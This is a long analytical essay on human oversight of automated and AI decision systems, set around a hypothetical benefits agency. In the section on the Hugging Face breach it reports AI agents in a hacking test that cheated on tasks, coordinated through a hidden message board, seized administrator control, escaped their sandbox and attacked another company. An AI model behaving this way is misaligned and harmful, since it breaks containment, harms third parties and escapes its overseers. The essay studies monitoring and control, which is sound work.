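A chain of oversight succeeds only if every link does, so its chance of success is the product of the chances at each link. Suppose an overseer has a 60% chance of controlling a system 400 points above it. If the developer adds one system in between and each link has an 80% chance, the chain succeeds 64% of the time, slightly better than the original 60%. If each link has a 75% chance, the chain succeeds only 56% of the time.

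With the best number of links for each game, Engels and colleagues calculate these chances of overseeing a system 400 points stronger:

| Game | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

The figure for debate is much less impressive than it looks, because a judge who guessed would be right half the time. Extra steps helped most in games where greater ability benefited the overseer more than its opponent. In Backdoor Code it benefited the saboteur more, and a single step worked best when the ability gap was large.

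These figures are calculated from fitted curves, since nobody ran the chains. The games are also simpler than real oversight, and the models attacked only because the researchers told them to. The calculation assumes that links fail independently, so a chain could do worse than these figures suggest if one link's mistake makes the next more likely. Engels and colleagues also note that the risk builds with repetition. If a developer needs a new chain for every new system and each chain has a 99% chance of holding, the chance that all have held falls to one half after 69 systems.

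### Ways to stop the regress

The chain of monitors checking monitors ends when people reach something they can check themselves. The agency could use a monitor much simpler than the system it watches. A rule that puts on hold any refusal where the claimant's file mentions a hospital stay takes a few lines of code, and a caseworker can test it on a handful of files. The small kernel that checks proofs in Lean plays a similar role in mathematics. But simple monitors catch only what someone thought to write into them, so the agency might still want a complex one for everything else.

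People can test a complex monitor without understanding it by planting errors. Airports test human screeners this way, with software that adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. The agency could give its monitor 400 claims with known mistakes. If the monitor flagged 380, the agency could estimate that it catches 95% of such errors, give or take 2 percentage points. Waiting for natural errors would take much longer. A random sample of 1,500 decisions would contain only about 15 errors, and a monitor that catches just 80% of errors would have a one-in-six chance of catching at least 14 of those 15.

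Planting an error can take much less skill than finding one. Someone who could never spot the flaw in a long calculation can change a figure in a correct one. Hospitals can do the same with old scans whose diagnoses later tests confirmed. Planted errors are therefore one of the few ways people can test a monitor whose job is too hard for them. But a monitor that catches the errors people invent may still miss the ones the system actually makes, which nobody may have imagined.

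An agency can also choose monitors of different origin, although a different brand name isn't enough to prevent shared errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that changing the model family, the style of instructions or the random starting point of training didn't eliminate them. But errors were less correlated between different models (0.24 on average) than between two models that differed only in their starting point (0.36 to 0.39). At the benefits agency, using different models would mean that both monitors miss about 140 of the same errors instead of about 200.

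It helps to measure the overlap before choosing monitors. Li and colleagues started with panels of the five or seven most accurate models and replaced at most two members of each, swapping models ranked in the top six for ones ranked 15th or lower. Their measure of the panels' diversity rose by between 25% and 56%, and accuracy rose slightly. A monitor that isn't a language model may differ even more. Software that compares a claim with tax records won't misread a letter, but it will repeat any mistake in the records.

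The agency's experienced caseworkers can check the monitor without knowing anything about how it works, by sampling the decisions it didn't flag. There are 970,700 of these a year, and 500 are wrong, or about one in 1,940. If the caseworkers found no errors in a sample of 1,500, they could be 95% confident that fewer than 0.2% of unflagged decisions, or about 1,900, were wrong. If an earlier audit had found about 10,000 errors in all, the monitor would be catching roughly 80% or more of them.

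People with ordinary expertise can therefore serve as the final check on benefit claims, but not on difficult scans or research proofs. For those, the best remaining checks are planted errors and later outcomes.

### The alarms before the attack on Hugging Face

A working monitor can still achieve nothing if people misjudge its alarms. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills in an environment that was supposed to cut them off from the internet and from each other. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some of those 198 may have been impossible. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat and began leaving each other messages in a service that supplied them with software.

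According to the technical report OpenAI published in August, a security tool detected agents scanning the company's internal network on 27 June. Staff traced the scanning to the hacking test and found the message board, but the people on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 5 July, after the agents' traffic made the service crash, another alert led staff to discover that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. Staff rebuilt the service and resumed testing two days later. The leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know about the message board or what it meant.

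OpenAI's agents reached the internet on 8 July and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, between 11 and 13 July without OpenAI noticing. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had been attacked, and the next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data were affected. On 19 July a security tool raised an alarm about agents' activity inside OpenAI's systems. On 20 July, a week after the attack ended, the investigation that followed the alarm linked the attack to OpenAI's agents.

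Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. A fairly simple monitor detected the scanning and raised the alarm two weeks before the attack, without having to understand what the agents were planning. As with the 97 emails at Knight Capital, people had the warning but didn't realise how serious it was. *The CASE Framework* recommends measuring how quickly staff respond to alerts and how well they do in drills. The National Law Review article suggests written procedures for when to escalate a problem and who reviews it. Both treat the people who answer alarms as part of what an organisation has to test.

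OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity if they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is a false alarm. The company is also working on a way to end tests automatically when nobody responds. Pausing by default lets people stop a system before they understand what it is doing. This is practical only if false alarms are rare, since staff who have to stop valuable work every day will be tempted to find reasons not to.

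OpenAI says that its current monitoring, which reads the agents' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI made this estimate once it knew what to look for, and the team would still have had to act on the alert. The company also plans overlapping, independent controls, and automated probes that regularly test whether those controls work.

### Why the investigators needed AI

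Three researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents used the main message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. Besides the messages, the researchers had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, many of them millions of tokens (words or parts of words) long. If the transcripts averaged only a million tokens, one person reading full time would need more than 30 years to finish them.

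The researchers therefore had AI agents do most of the reading, using about $400,000 worth of computing that OpenAI provided for free. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis, which was often hard to understand and didn't always highlight the most important findings.

They also made mistakes. One left a large amount of data out of a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. They tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. When an attacking agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and gave it a harmless description, the analysis didn't make clear that this was deceptive. METR found no sign that GPT-5.6 Sol had lied to the researchers, but couldn't rule it out.

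The researchers tried to check the analysis by reading parts of the record themselves, but a short extract made little sense without the surrounding text. Sampling worked better on the narrower question of whether they had the right transcripts. They picked 100 messages at random, looked for the action that had produced each one, and estimated that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the activity on the board. Sampling suited this question because each message had a definite source to look for, whereas a summary of an agent's intentions has to be compared with everything the agent did.

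METR thinks a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the AI's errors, but that people alone couldn't have done a similar investigation in the time available. The investigators were specialists in AI behaviour, and they still had to take much of the analysis on trust.

The main facts don't depend on that trust, because two companies with separate records reached the same conclusion. By the time OpenAI told Hugging Face which stolen credentials it had found, Hugging Face had already replaced two of them and had found the name of one of OpenAI's servers in its own investigation. The agents' aims are less certain. OpenAI says they were trying to steal solutions to their tasks, while METR concludes that they were mainly trying to find out how the test scored their answers.

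## Whether people who govern through tools still govern

Premise 6 is that people who act through technical tools are still governing. But however well the tools work, an official who acts on every audit report and every warning from a monitor may only be carrying out decisions machines have already made.

The doubt is most serious when a government makes the decisions, because governments can force people to comply. A customer who dislikes one bank's software can try another bank, but a benefit claimant can apply to only one agency.

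### Danaher's argument

Danaher calls a system of government an "algocracy" if algorithms organise the information behind its decisions and so limit what people in the system can do. He uses the word neutrally and doesn't mean that machines have seized power. His 2016 argument is short:

- Legitimate public decisions require procedures that people can understand and take part in.
- Growing reliance on algorithms makes it harder for people to do either.
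- Relying on algorithms therefore threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

Danaher defends the claim about legitimacy by arguing that both results and procedure matter, so a gain in accuracy may not make up for a loss of understanding. If only results mattered, a court could mistreat witnesses whenever this made its verdicts more accurate. A purely procedural view would accept a process that clearly led to bad decisions, as long as it treated people with respect.

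Danaher models his argument on the philosopher David Estlund's argument against epistocracy, or rule by the people who know best. Estlund argues that even if some political decisions are better than others, and some people are better at finding them, it doesn't follow that those people should be in charge, because a government must be able to justify its procedures with reasons that people can understand. Danaher thinks algorithms may fail this test even more often than experts do.

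Danaher illustrates the loss of understanding with Amazon warehouses, where software puts each item wherever a shelf has space. Workers know this is efficient, but they can't find anything without directions from the software. He fears that public administration could end up in the same position after a series of changes that each seemed sensible.

In his view, people need to know more than a program's purpose, though not every detail of it. A taxpayer who knows only that software looks for likely tax evaders can't question the factors it uses. Even this much understanding is hard to provide because companies and governments keep programs secret, machine learning produces rules that nobody wrote, and each program may depend on many others.

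*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) also treats opacity as a defect in legitimacy, but it mainly calls for a governing framework whose reasons ordinary people can understand. An agency may find that framework easier to explain than its model's calculations.

### Review, enhancement and recording

Danaher doesn't want governments to give up algorithms. An understaffed tax office could use them to find evasion that its officials would miss, and a carefully built program might avoid some of the officials' prejudices. He therefore considers four ways to keep these benefits while restoring people's understanding.

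Human review is the most familiar way to govern automated decisions, but a reviewer may be unable to follow an opaque system. If the law allowed only systems that people can understand, usually only experts would understand them, so citizens and judges would have to take the experts' word for what a system was doing. Danaher says this would replace rule by algorithms with rule by experts.

He also considers drugs or implants that improve memory and reasoning. A modest improvement might bring more people up to the level of today's experts, but that wouldn't help with a system too complex for any human. The technology might also reach only the rich, and people would still need to learn how the systems work.

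Danaher sees more promise in combining these two remedies. The law would limit governments to systems that the most capable people can understand, and enhancement would let many more people understand them. He doubts that suitable enhancements will arrive in time.

Other writers have suggested that citizens record officials, just as officials collect data on citizens. A claimant who recorded her interview could prove that she attended it. But she couldn't learn from the recording why a program gave her 70 points, because the device only collects data, which she must interpret herself.

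### A personal AI assistant

The last remedy is to give each citizen an AI assistant that helps her understand the algorithms affecting her life. Such assistants were mostly a prediction when Danaher wrote about them, but many people now have an AI assistant on their phones. A claimant could show it her refusal letter and ask whether the decision followed the law and which documents to send with an appeal.

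Danaher objects that tools for analysing data most benefit organisations that hold a lot of it. The claimant's assistant can read her file but not the invented agency's other 999,999 decisions, so it can't tell her whether the system refuses people like her unusually often.

Most people also can't build an assistant, so they depend on the company that makes it. Suppose the agency wrongly refuses 6,000 people a year, and 30% of them ask the same company's assistant for help. The company's systems would handle 1,800 of these cases a year. The company could discover a faulty rule before the agency or a court did, and then decide whether to tell anyone. It could also make the assistant less willing to recommend appeals, and an individual user would be unlikely to notice.

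Even an honest assistant may leave its user with little to do. Suppose its advice on whether to appeal is right in 95 cases out of 100, while claimants deciding alone are right in 70. A claimant who wants the best result should always follow the advice, even when she can't see the reason for it. She would then be relying on one machine to respond to another, without understanding any better why her claim was refused.

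Danaher supports this objection with evidence from chess. Drawing on a 2013 book by the economist Tyler Cowen, he reports that teams of people and computers were playing the best chess in the world. The people on the best teams weren't the strongest players. Top players tended to overrule the computer too often, so a teammate who deferred to it could be better.

That evidence is too old to show how such teams do now. Chess programs have become much stronger, and it's doubtful that a human partner still adds much. In correspondence chess, where the rules let players consult programs, most games at the top level end in draws. In the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, which were on other tasks, combining a human with a stronger AI produced worse results than the AI alone. If the same is true in chess, Danaher's example no longer shows that people gain from the partnership, but it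 supports his worry about deference even more strongly.

His objection is weaker when the assistant gives its user something she can check. If it points out that the agency counted the same payslip twice, she can look at the two entries and argue the point herself. She has learned something about her case, even though a machine found it. If the assistant tells her only that her appeal has a 12% chance of success, she has to take its word.

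Danaher also imagines people merging with computers to understand data as an algorithm does. He calls this highly speculative. Such a merger might also leave no separate individuals whose participation a government would have to protect.

### Experts, results and appeals

People already depend on experts and instruments they don't understand, so it may seem unfair to hold algorithms to a higher standard. Danaher accepts that people depend on experts in this way, but he sees it as a compromise worth improving on and thinks data analysis will widen the gap between experts and everyone else. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) points out that human decisions can also be opaque, but that institutions have developed ways to deal with this, such as written criteria and decisions by panels. Institutions have had less time to do the same for algorithms.

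The comparison with instruments works best when people can test the instrument. Someone who knows no physics can put a thermometer in icy water and see whether it reads 0°C. An official can similarly test a monitoring tool by planting known errors and seeing whether it catches them. If nobody can test a tool this way, people's trust in thermometers is no reason to trust that tool.

Contrary to another reply, good results are not enough to make a decision legitimate. If a private company broke into the benefits agency's computers and began deciding claims with half as many errors, claimants would be better off on average, but the company would have no right to decide. *Legitimate power, illegitimate automation* points out that writers often confuse the right to make decisions with accuracy, efficiency or public acceptance.

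A right to contest decisions is a better candidate and seems to require less understanding. A claimant who learns that the agency refused her because she missed an interview can send proof that she was in hospital. She doesn't need to know how the model combined the interview with other facts. But if her letter gives only a score, she can appeal but won't know what to say. *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* (2022) argues that opacity harms people by hiding how they could affect an algorithm's result, and that this harm can remain even after other worries about opacity are resolved.

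Danaher's demand that people be able to question the factors behind a decision is close to this view. The two differ more over what citizens should be able to do together. A claimant can contest the refusal of her own claim without learning that the same rule has harmed thousands of others. *Beyond transparency* argues that individual explanations and published technical details both leave people dependent on experts and officials. It proposes explanations that help the public examine the power a whole system exercises and decide who is responsible for it.

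Published responses to Danaher disagree about how much opacity matters in itself. Volkov (2025) argues in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy* that opacity makes a government illegitimate only when it leads to violations of the public's rights or of duties owed to the public. He adds that algorithms don't seem to be bound by those duties as human rulers are, so critics need a different reason to call rule by algorithms illegitimate. This may be a good reply where an algorithm itself rules, but it seems less useful for a benefits agency, whose officials still owe claimants reasons when they use a program.

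Chomanski (2022), in *Legitimacy and automated decisions*, thinks that Danaher's argument has troubling implications for social justice, but that governments still have good reasons to use algorithms. He distinguishes programs that people can't understand because they can't read code from programs that even specialists may not understand. Education could help with the first kind, but someone appealing a decision that has just taken away her income probably won't have time to learn programming first.

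Danaher also considers a reply based on the extended mind thesis, which holds that the things people use to think can be part of their minds, as an email folder can be part of someone's memory. If so, an AI tool might be part of an official's understanding. Danaher answers that the thesis is controversial and that legitimate participation requires conscious understanding. Someone who uses a calculator, for example, isn't conscious of the steps that produce the answer.

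That seems right about understanding, but people can control things without being conscious of every step. A driver controls her car without following what happens in the engine. So whether officials control a system is a separate question from whether they, or the people it affects, understand how it works.

### Two officials and one system

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) propose two conditions that any system under human control must meet. They developed the conditions mainly for weapons but also apply them to self-driving cars.

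They call one condition tracking, which means that the system has to respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts those reasons depend on, so that it would act differently if those facts were different. They give the example of a program that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. It did well only because most of the wolves were standing in snow, and it would have called a husky in snow a wolf.

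The other condition, tracing, requires at least one person who helped to design or use the system to be in a position to understand what it can do and how it may affect the world. That person must also understand that others may hold her responsible for those effects.

Suppose Ines runs the hypothetical benefits agency. She applies the legal rules on entitlement, decides how many errors of each kind to tolerate, reads the results of random audits and can suspend the system. Paul works for her and approves every decision that the monitor doesn't flag.

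Ines can be in control even though she never sees most claims. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that a person can control a system from a distance, and that the reasons it tracks may come from its designers or from legislators. If the law changes so that a hospital stay excuses a missed interview, and the system then pays claimants it would previously have refused, it is tracking a human reason.

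A good audit result doesn't prove that it is. The system might refuse people who list no landline because, in its training data, they usually turned out to be ineligible. Its decisions could be 99% correct this year and much worse once eligible people gave up their landlines too. To check for this, Ines could have her staff rerun some claims with only the phone number changed. If this turns payments into refusals, the system is responding to something that isn't a valid reason to refuse a claim.

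She can meet the tracing condition without understanding the model's mathematics. She needs to know which kinds of claim it gets wrong, how often, and what happens to people it wrongly refuses. She must also accept that she will answer for those refusals. She doesn't know enough if she reads only a summary marked "performance satisfactory".

Paul approves 970,700 decisions a year. If he reviewed them one at a time for eight hours a day, 220 days a year, he would have about six and a half seconds for each. The agency would send the same letters if a timer approved the decisions instead. Chiodo and colleagues would call his role trivial monitoring, because he can stop a decision but can't otherwise affect it.

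Ines and the legislators, rather than Paul, may still control the decisions he approves. Without them, there might be no human control. Suppose nobody reads the audits, and the engineers who built the monitor know it misses 5% of errors but assume Paul will catch them. Paul knows he is responsible for what he signs but believes the monitor misses nothing. Tracing requires both knowledge of the monitor's limits and awareness of responsibility, and the engineers and Paul each have only one. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a similar gap between programmers who know a weapon's limits and commanders who overestimate it.

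Paul would be governing something if his job were to investigate a small random sample of unflagged decisions before the letters went out, and to hold back the whole day's batch if he found too many mistakes. He would approve far fewer decisions himself but have more influence over the decisions as a whole.

Ines could meet both conditions and still have no right to her power. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people can be in control of a system that serves bad ends. A commander who knowingly uses a weapon for an unlawful attack is in control of it, so a court can hold him responsible. Their conditions also require understanding from someone who designs or uses the system, whereas Danaher requires it from the people subject to the system. Ines's power would be easier to justify if elected legislators had authorised it, and if the public had a say in the rules, as administrative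 law often requires.

### Blame without power

If the monitor fails and thousands of people lose their benefits, Paul will be on record as having approved every refusal. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position the moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. In a 2019 passage quoted in The Straits Times' *Why it’s hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, she writes that the person in this position "bears the brunt of the moral and legal responsibilities" when an automated system fails.

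Blaming that person can be unfair even if she made a mistake. The Straits Times describes an experiment at Volvo Cars in which almost 30% of people let a semi-autonomous car drive straight into an object. When so many people make the same mistake, firing one driver won't make the next one much safer. The company has more power to prevent these crashes, because it can redesign the car or change what it asks drivers to do.

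The arrangement can also keep a faulty system in use, because an agency that responds to each scandal by disciplining whoever signed the letters may never examine the program. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) describes a related incentive created by laws that exempt systems in which a person plays some part. Under such laws, organisations have a reason to claim that there is a "human in the loop" without explaining what the human does.

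Chiodo and colleagues argue that organisations can't easily avoid the problem by involving people more. If a caseworker answers 20 questions while the system works through a claim, her answers make it clearer how the system reached its result, but harder to say whether she or the program caused a mistake. They see an unavoidable trade-off between explaining a decision and assigning responsibility for it.

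Some people who supervise machines have a fair chance of meeting their responsibilities. Airlines train pilots in how the automation works and how it can fail, and encourage them to fly by hand sometimes to keep their skills, according to The Straits Times. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven place part of the duty on designers, who should enable users to check that a system will let them do what they are responsible for. Paul has had no such training, and no amount of training would let him judge a claim in six and a half seconds.

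### When the company being checked supplies the checker

Ines can also lose control to a supplier. Suppose the agency buys its decision system and its monitor from the same company, whose engineers choose how sensitive the monitor is.

The company could switch from the more sensitive setting described earlier to the less sensitive one and report that suspicious decisions had fallen from 29,300 a year to 12,950, although its system was making as many errors as before. The engineers might have an honest reason for the switch, such as reducing false alarms. But 1,500 more wrong decisions would go out each year without review, and a company with a contract to renew would have decided that this was acceptable.

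According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Algorithms and the justification of power*, the philosopher Seth Lazar thinks people with power need a good purpose, must use their power in the right way, and must have proper authority for it, which ultimately comes from the public. His main concern is that the designers of algorithmic systems can shape society's direction without that authority. The company with the monitor has a little of this power, because its choice of setting affects who gets a second look.

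Ines could take this power back by choosing the setting herself and having her own staff audit a random sample. She would also need a contract that let her replace the monitor without replacing the decision system. If she couldn't afford to leave the supplier, she might understand what was wrong and still be unable to change it.

It is harder to be independent of a supplier when only its tools are good enough. For example, the people investigating the attack on Hugging Face relied on an OpenAI model to analyse what OpenAI's agents had done. Hugging Face's own records supported the main facts, but an outside investigator will often have no such records.

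Public ownership of the tools wouldn't by itself ensure that people govern. The Australian government ran Robodebt, but its control gave claimants little protection. An agency that builds its own monitor can also choose a setting that makes the agency look good, so someone outside it still needs to be able to check the monitor.

### Choices about the standard

A tool can tell Ines how well her system meets a standard, but the standard depends partly on what people value. Suppose her staff offer her two versions of the system:

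| | Wrongful refusals | Wrongful payments | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 6,000 | 4,000 | 10,000 |
| Version B | 3,000 | 9,000 | 12,000 |

Version A makes fewer errors, so it is better if all errors are equally bad. If one wrongful refusal is as bad as w wrongful payments, version B is better when

3,000w + 9,000 < 6,000w + 4,000, so w > 5/3 ≈ 1.7

Software can do this calculation and estimate the numbers in the table. It can also track what happens to people after a wrongful refusal, such as how many fall behind on their rent. These facts should influence the choice of w, but two people could agree on all of them and still disagree about how much public money is worth spending to keep one family from losing its home.

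If the agency asked an AI system to work out w from a survey, someone would still have to decide whether to survey taxpayers, claimants or everyone, and whether a strong objection from a few people should outweigh a mild preference among many. The system could instead infer w from past decisions, but one trained on the Dutch tax administration's old decisions might conclude that small mistakes deserved very large penalties.

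Officials could also let an AI system choose w and promise to accept the answer. This would still be a human choice, much as tossing a coin to settle a question is a choice to rely on the coin. The officials would remain responsible for the result, but they would have given up setting the standard, which is part of governing. AI advice could lead them to give this up more gradually, since AI systems are already better than expert human persuaders at changing people's minds.

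Before anything is calculated, legislators have to decide whether a missed interview should count against a claimant at all, whether to refuse even accurate automation for some uses, and who may change the rules. An AI system can set out the arguments on each side or point out that two rules conflict. If it recommends a rule, legislators still need a reason for adopting the rule that they can give to the people it affects.

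People also discover what they want from a standard by seeing its results. The agency's rules might not cover hospital stays because nobody thought of them. An audit based on those rules won't reveal the gap, so Ines may learn that the rules need changing only if she reads some of the refused claims herself.

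## What technical support would have to provide

An agency that wants people to govern its automated decisions needs requirements it can test, because a tool can seem adequate in its design and still fail in use. Researchers and regulators have published several lists of what effective oversight requires. These lists are a good starting point, but they contain little about overseers who have less expertise than the system.

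### What the published lists ask for

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) sets four conditions for a person to oversee a system effectively. She needs causal power, the ability to change what the system does or its effects. She needs epistemic access, or enough knowledge to recognise a risk and know what would reduce it. She needs self-control, which she may lose if she is exhausted or so bored by the job that her mind wanders. She also needs fitting intentions, which means she wants to reduce the risks. A racist official who oversees university admissions could meet the other three conditions and still overrule the system whenever it ranked people of colour highly.

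Gaube and colleagues cover much of the same ground. They ask whether the overseer has the right information, notices it and interprets it correctly. They also ask whether she can act and whether acting would help in the circumstances. They tried their framework on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, they found a risk that two official overseers would each leave the oversight to the other.

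The EDPS adopts the conditions from Sterz and colleagues but replaces self-control with actual freedom to override the system. That freedom depends more on the operator's employer than on her state of mind.

All three sources treat oversight as a way to reduce harm and warn that giving someone the job without the means to do it achieves little. They offer less guidance for cases where the system is better at the task than the overseer. Sterz and colleagues list expertise as one factor that helps, since an experienced doctor is more likely to notice a wrong diagnosis. The EDPS says that only someone with expertise in radiology might be able to effectively oversee a system that reads MRI scans. Neither suggests a substitute for that expertise if the system outperforms every radiologist.

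Sterz and colleagues mention a technique that makes the reviewer's task easier. The program gives a set of answers that has a chosen probability, such as 95%, of containing the right one. If the set has only one answer, the decision goes ahead automatically. Otherwise, a person chooses from the set. On some tasks this has made decisions more accurate. A nurse who couldn't pick the right diagnosis out of 20 might be able to choose between two. But nobody reviews the decision when the program gives only one answer, even if that answer is wrong, and the 95% holds only while new cases resemble those used to calibrate the program.

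According to Sterz and colleagues, an overseer needs to know only enough to reduce the risk. Some non-experts could meet that standard. A hospital manager who can't read a scan might learn from tests that a monitor misses half of all planted errors, and that could be enough for her to suspend the system. But Sterz and colleagues leave open how much knowledge is enough. Gaube and colleagues list the evaluation of oversight as an unsolved problem, and the EDPS calls for standard ways to measure it.

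### From governing to requirements

The three parts of governing lead to six requirements, and two more keep the arrangement working over time:

- **Setting the standard** takes a standard that people can check decisions against.
- **Telling whether decisions meet it** takes access to the records and the system, a measured detection rate, and checks that don't miss the same cases the system gets wrong.
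- **Changing, stopping or undoing decisions** takes the power to act in time, and a way for affected people to contest a decision.
- **Keeping this up** takes staff who stay skilled, and a safe default for when a tool fails.

### A clear standard and complete records

"Decisions must be fair and accurate" is too vague to apply as a standard, because hardly any decision clearly breaks it. The invented benefits agency could test its standard by having two experienced caseworkers separately decide the same 500 claims using the written rules. Suppose they disagree on 40. If each claim has one right answer, yes or no, one caseworker must be wrong in each disagreement, so at least 40 of their 1,000 answers (4%) are wrong. The agency couldn't rely on a single caseworker's answers to measure a system that errs 1% of the time. It would have to clarify the rules or investigate claims more thoroughly.

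The EDPS says that when rules deliberately leave room for discretion, staff need criteria for judging whether a decision is good. Agreement on how to apply a rule also shows only that the rule is clear, not that it is fair. Dutch officials, for example, might have agreed perfectly about which parents had to repay a whole year's childcare allowance.

An auditor could test the records by picking 100 old decisions at random. For each, staff would have to produce the data the system used, the version that ran, its output and anything a person changed. The auditor would then rerun the case to check whether the result was the same. A log that keeps every output but overwrites the inputs would fail this test. If the agency corrected a claimant's income after refusing the claim, for example, nobody could tell from the log what figure the system had used. The auditor must also test the system in daily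 use, because a supplier could provide a demonstration copy that behaves better.

### Planted errors of realistic difficulty

The EDPS recommends planting errors, as airports do with fake weapons, mainly because telling staff straight away whether they caught each one helps keep them alert. The agency could also use planted errors to measure how often staff detect mistakes, which it can't do by counting how often they agree with a system. According to an audit that the EDPS cites, Spanish police followed VioGén, a program that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases. That rate could reflect either good judgement or blind trust.

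The agency should test its monitor and reviewers together by measuring how many planted errors get corrected. If the monitor flags 95% of the errors and reviewers correct 60% of those, 57% of the errors get corrected.

The errors also have to be hard enough. Suppose the agency plants 300 crude mistakes, such as an impossible date of birth, and 100 subtle ones. The monitor flags all the crude ones and half the subtle ones, for a score of

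(300 + 50)/400 = 87.5%

If nine in ten of the system's real errors are subtle, the monitor will flag only

0.1 × 100% + 0.9 × 50% = 55%

of them. A supplier that chose the planted errors itself could get almost any score it wanted. The agency can make the test more realistic by copying mistakes from its own audits into other files. It has to remove the planted claims before any letters go out.

Planted errors can also reveal something about reviewers' intentions. The EDPS describes experiments with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending, who were no more likely to follow an AI system's fair recommendations than its unfair ones. Employees tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. A benefits agency could test for a similar bias by planting 200 wrongful refusals and 200 overpayments that are about equally hard to spot. If reviewers corrected 150 of the overpayments but only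 90 of the refusals, they might be protecting the budget at claimants' expense.

### When the monitor misses what the system gets wrong

A monitor can do well on planted errors and still be blind to an important kind of real error. Suppose 3,000 of the system's 10,000 errors come from mistakes in tax records. The monitor reads the same records, so it flags none of these, but it flags 95% of the other 7,000. Its true detection rate is

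0.95 × 7,000/10,000 = 66.5%

If the agency plants errors only in claims with accurate tax records, it will still measure 95%. Buying the monitor from a different company wouldn't make the two programs independent if both relied on the same data.

To find the problem, auditors need evidence that neither program used, such as payslips or a phone call to an employer. They should check a random sample of the system's decisions before reviewers correct any. A sample of 1,500 would contain only about 15 errors, but that can be enough to expose a large gap. If the monitor catches 66.5% of errors, it would miss about five of the 15. If it caught 95%, the chance of missing five or more would be less than one in 1,000.

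Human checkers can also make the same mistakes as each other. The EDPS recommends the "four-eyes principle", in which a second person checks an important decision. The second person can review the first person's decision, or the two can decide without seeing each other's answers, which keeps the first answer from influencing the second. Two people with the same training may still overlook the same things.

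### Stopping, undoing and contesting

Sterz and colleagues warn of "pseudo-options", which only seem to give a person influence. Their examples include a stop button that doesn't work and a workplace where people ignore what the overseer does. At the benefits agency, a button might stop the program but not the printing of letters it had already written.

Speed matters because the system makes about 4,500 decisions each working day. If a faulty update started refusing everyone and staff took three days to stop it, about 13,600 people would be affected. At 24 minutes a case, the agency's 50 reviewers would need nearly 14 working days to go through them all, and claimants would have no money in the meantime. The agency could prevent most of this by holding every letter for one day. It could also restore payments first and check the cases afterwards.

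An unannounced drill can test both abilities by sending staff a realistic alert, then measuring how long they take to stop the last letter and how long it would take to restore the last payment. The drill should include junior staff, who may have permission to intervene but be afraid to. Sterz and colleagues point out that people who must file a report whenever they override a system may not correct a mistake they can't easily explain.

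The success rate of appeals can overstate how well an appeals process corrects wrongful refusals. Suppose the agency wrongly refuses 6,000 claimants in a year, 1,000 of them appeal, and 800 win. The agency could advertise that 80% of these appeals succeed, even though only about 13% of the people it wrongly refused got their money.

To learn that figure, the agency has to find wrongful refusals without waiting for appeals. If it refuses 200,000 claims a year, a random sample of 1,500 refusals would contain about 45 wrongful ones, and the agency could check how many of those people had already obtained a correction. If only six had, it would know the appeals process wasn't reaching most of them. The EDPS also suggests providing anonymous ways to report mistakes and telling people what changed as a result.

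### Staff who stay skilled, and tools that fail safely

To check that reviewers can still decide claims themselves, the agency could give each one 50 claims a year to decide without the system, then compare her decisions with the results of careful investigations. Sending every reviewer on an annual course wouldn't show this. For a reviewer who is right 97% of the time, the margin of error on 50 claims is nearly 5 percentage points, which is too wide to judge her fairly. For all 50 reviewers together, the margin is about 0.7 points, which is small enough to show whether the group is getting worse from year to year.

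Training works better if people practise on failures. The EDPS cites research in which showing people a system's mistakes during training reduced automation bias. It also describes Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice disrupted the speed readings and the autopilot disengaged, leaving control to pilots who had too little training in flying manually in such conditions. They didn't recognise that the plane had stalled.

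A tool can also fail without anyone noticing. The agency's policy might require decisions to stop when the monitor is down, while its software treats no reply from the monitor as "no problem found". Staff can test this by disconnecting the monitor, with a manager standing by, and checking whether any letters go out.

The agency can also have its software send the monitor a planted error every 24 minutes, or 20 in an eight-hour day. A working monitor misses 5% of them, so a single miss means little, but the chance of missing a particular three in a row is

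0.05³ = 1 in 8,000

If the system stopped after three misses in a row, it would stop by mistake about once every two years. If the monitor really broke down, the system would stop within 72 minutes, after making about 680 decisions. Because of the one-day hold, none of the letters would have gone out by then.

Stopping isn't always safe, however. A person already receiving benefits should keep getting them while the monitor is down, and someone with a new claim may need a provisional payment. A car on a motorway can't safely stop where it is. The EDPS warns against assuming that a system will hand over to a person when it meets a situation it can't handle, because handing over requires a built-in mechanism.

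### A package for the benefits agency

The agency's 50 reviewers work a total of 88,000 hours a year. The agency could combine the monitor described earlier, which flags 29,300 decisions a year, with the one-day hold and the tests above. Its own staff would choose the monitor's setting and plant the errors. Most planted errors would test only the monitor, but about 380 a year would also reach reviewers.

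| Work | Hours a year |
|---|---|
| Reviewing flagged decisions | 76,700 |
| Investigating 1,500 random decisions | 3,000 |
| Investigating 1,500 random refusals | 3,000 |
| Deciding claims without the system, to test skill | 2,500 |
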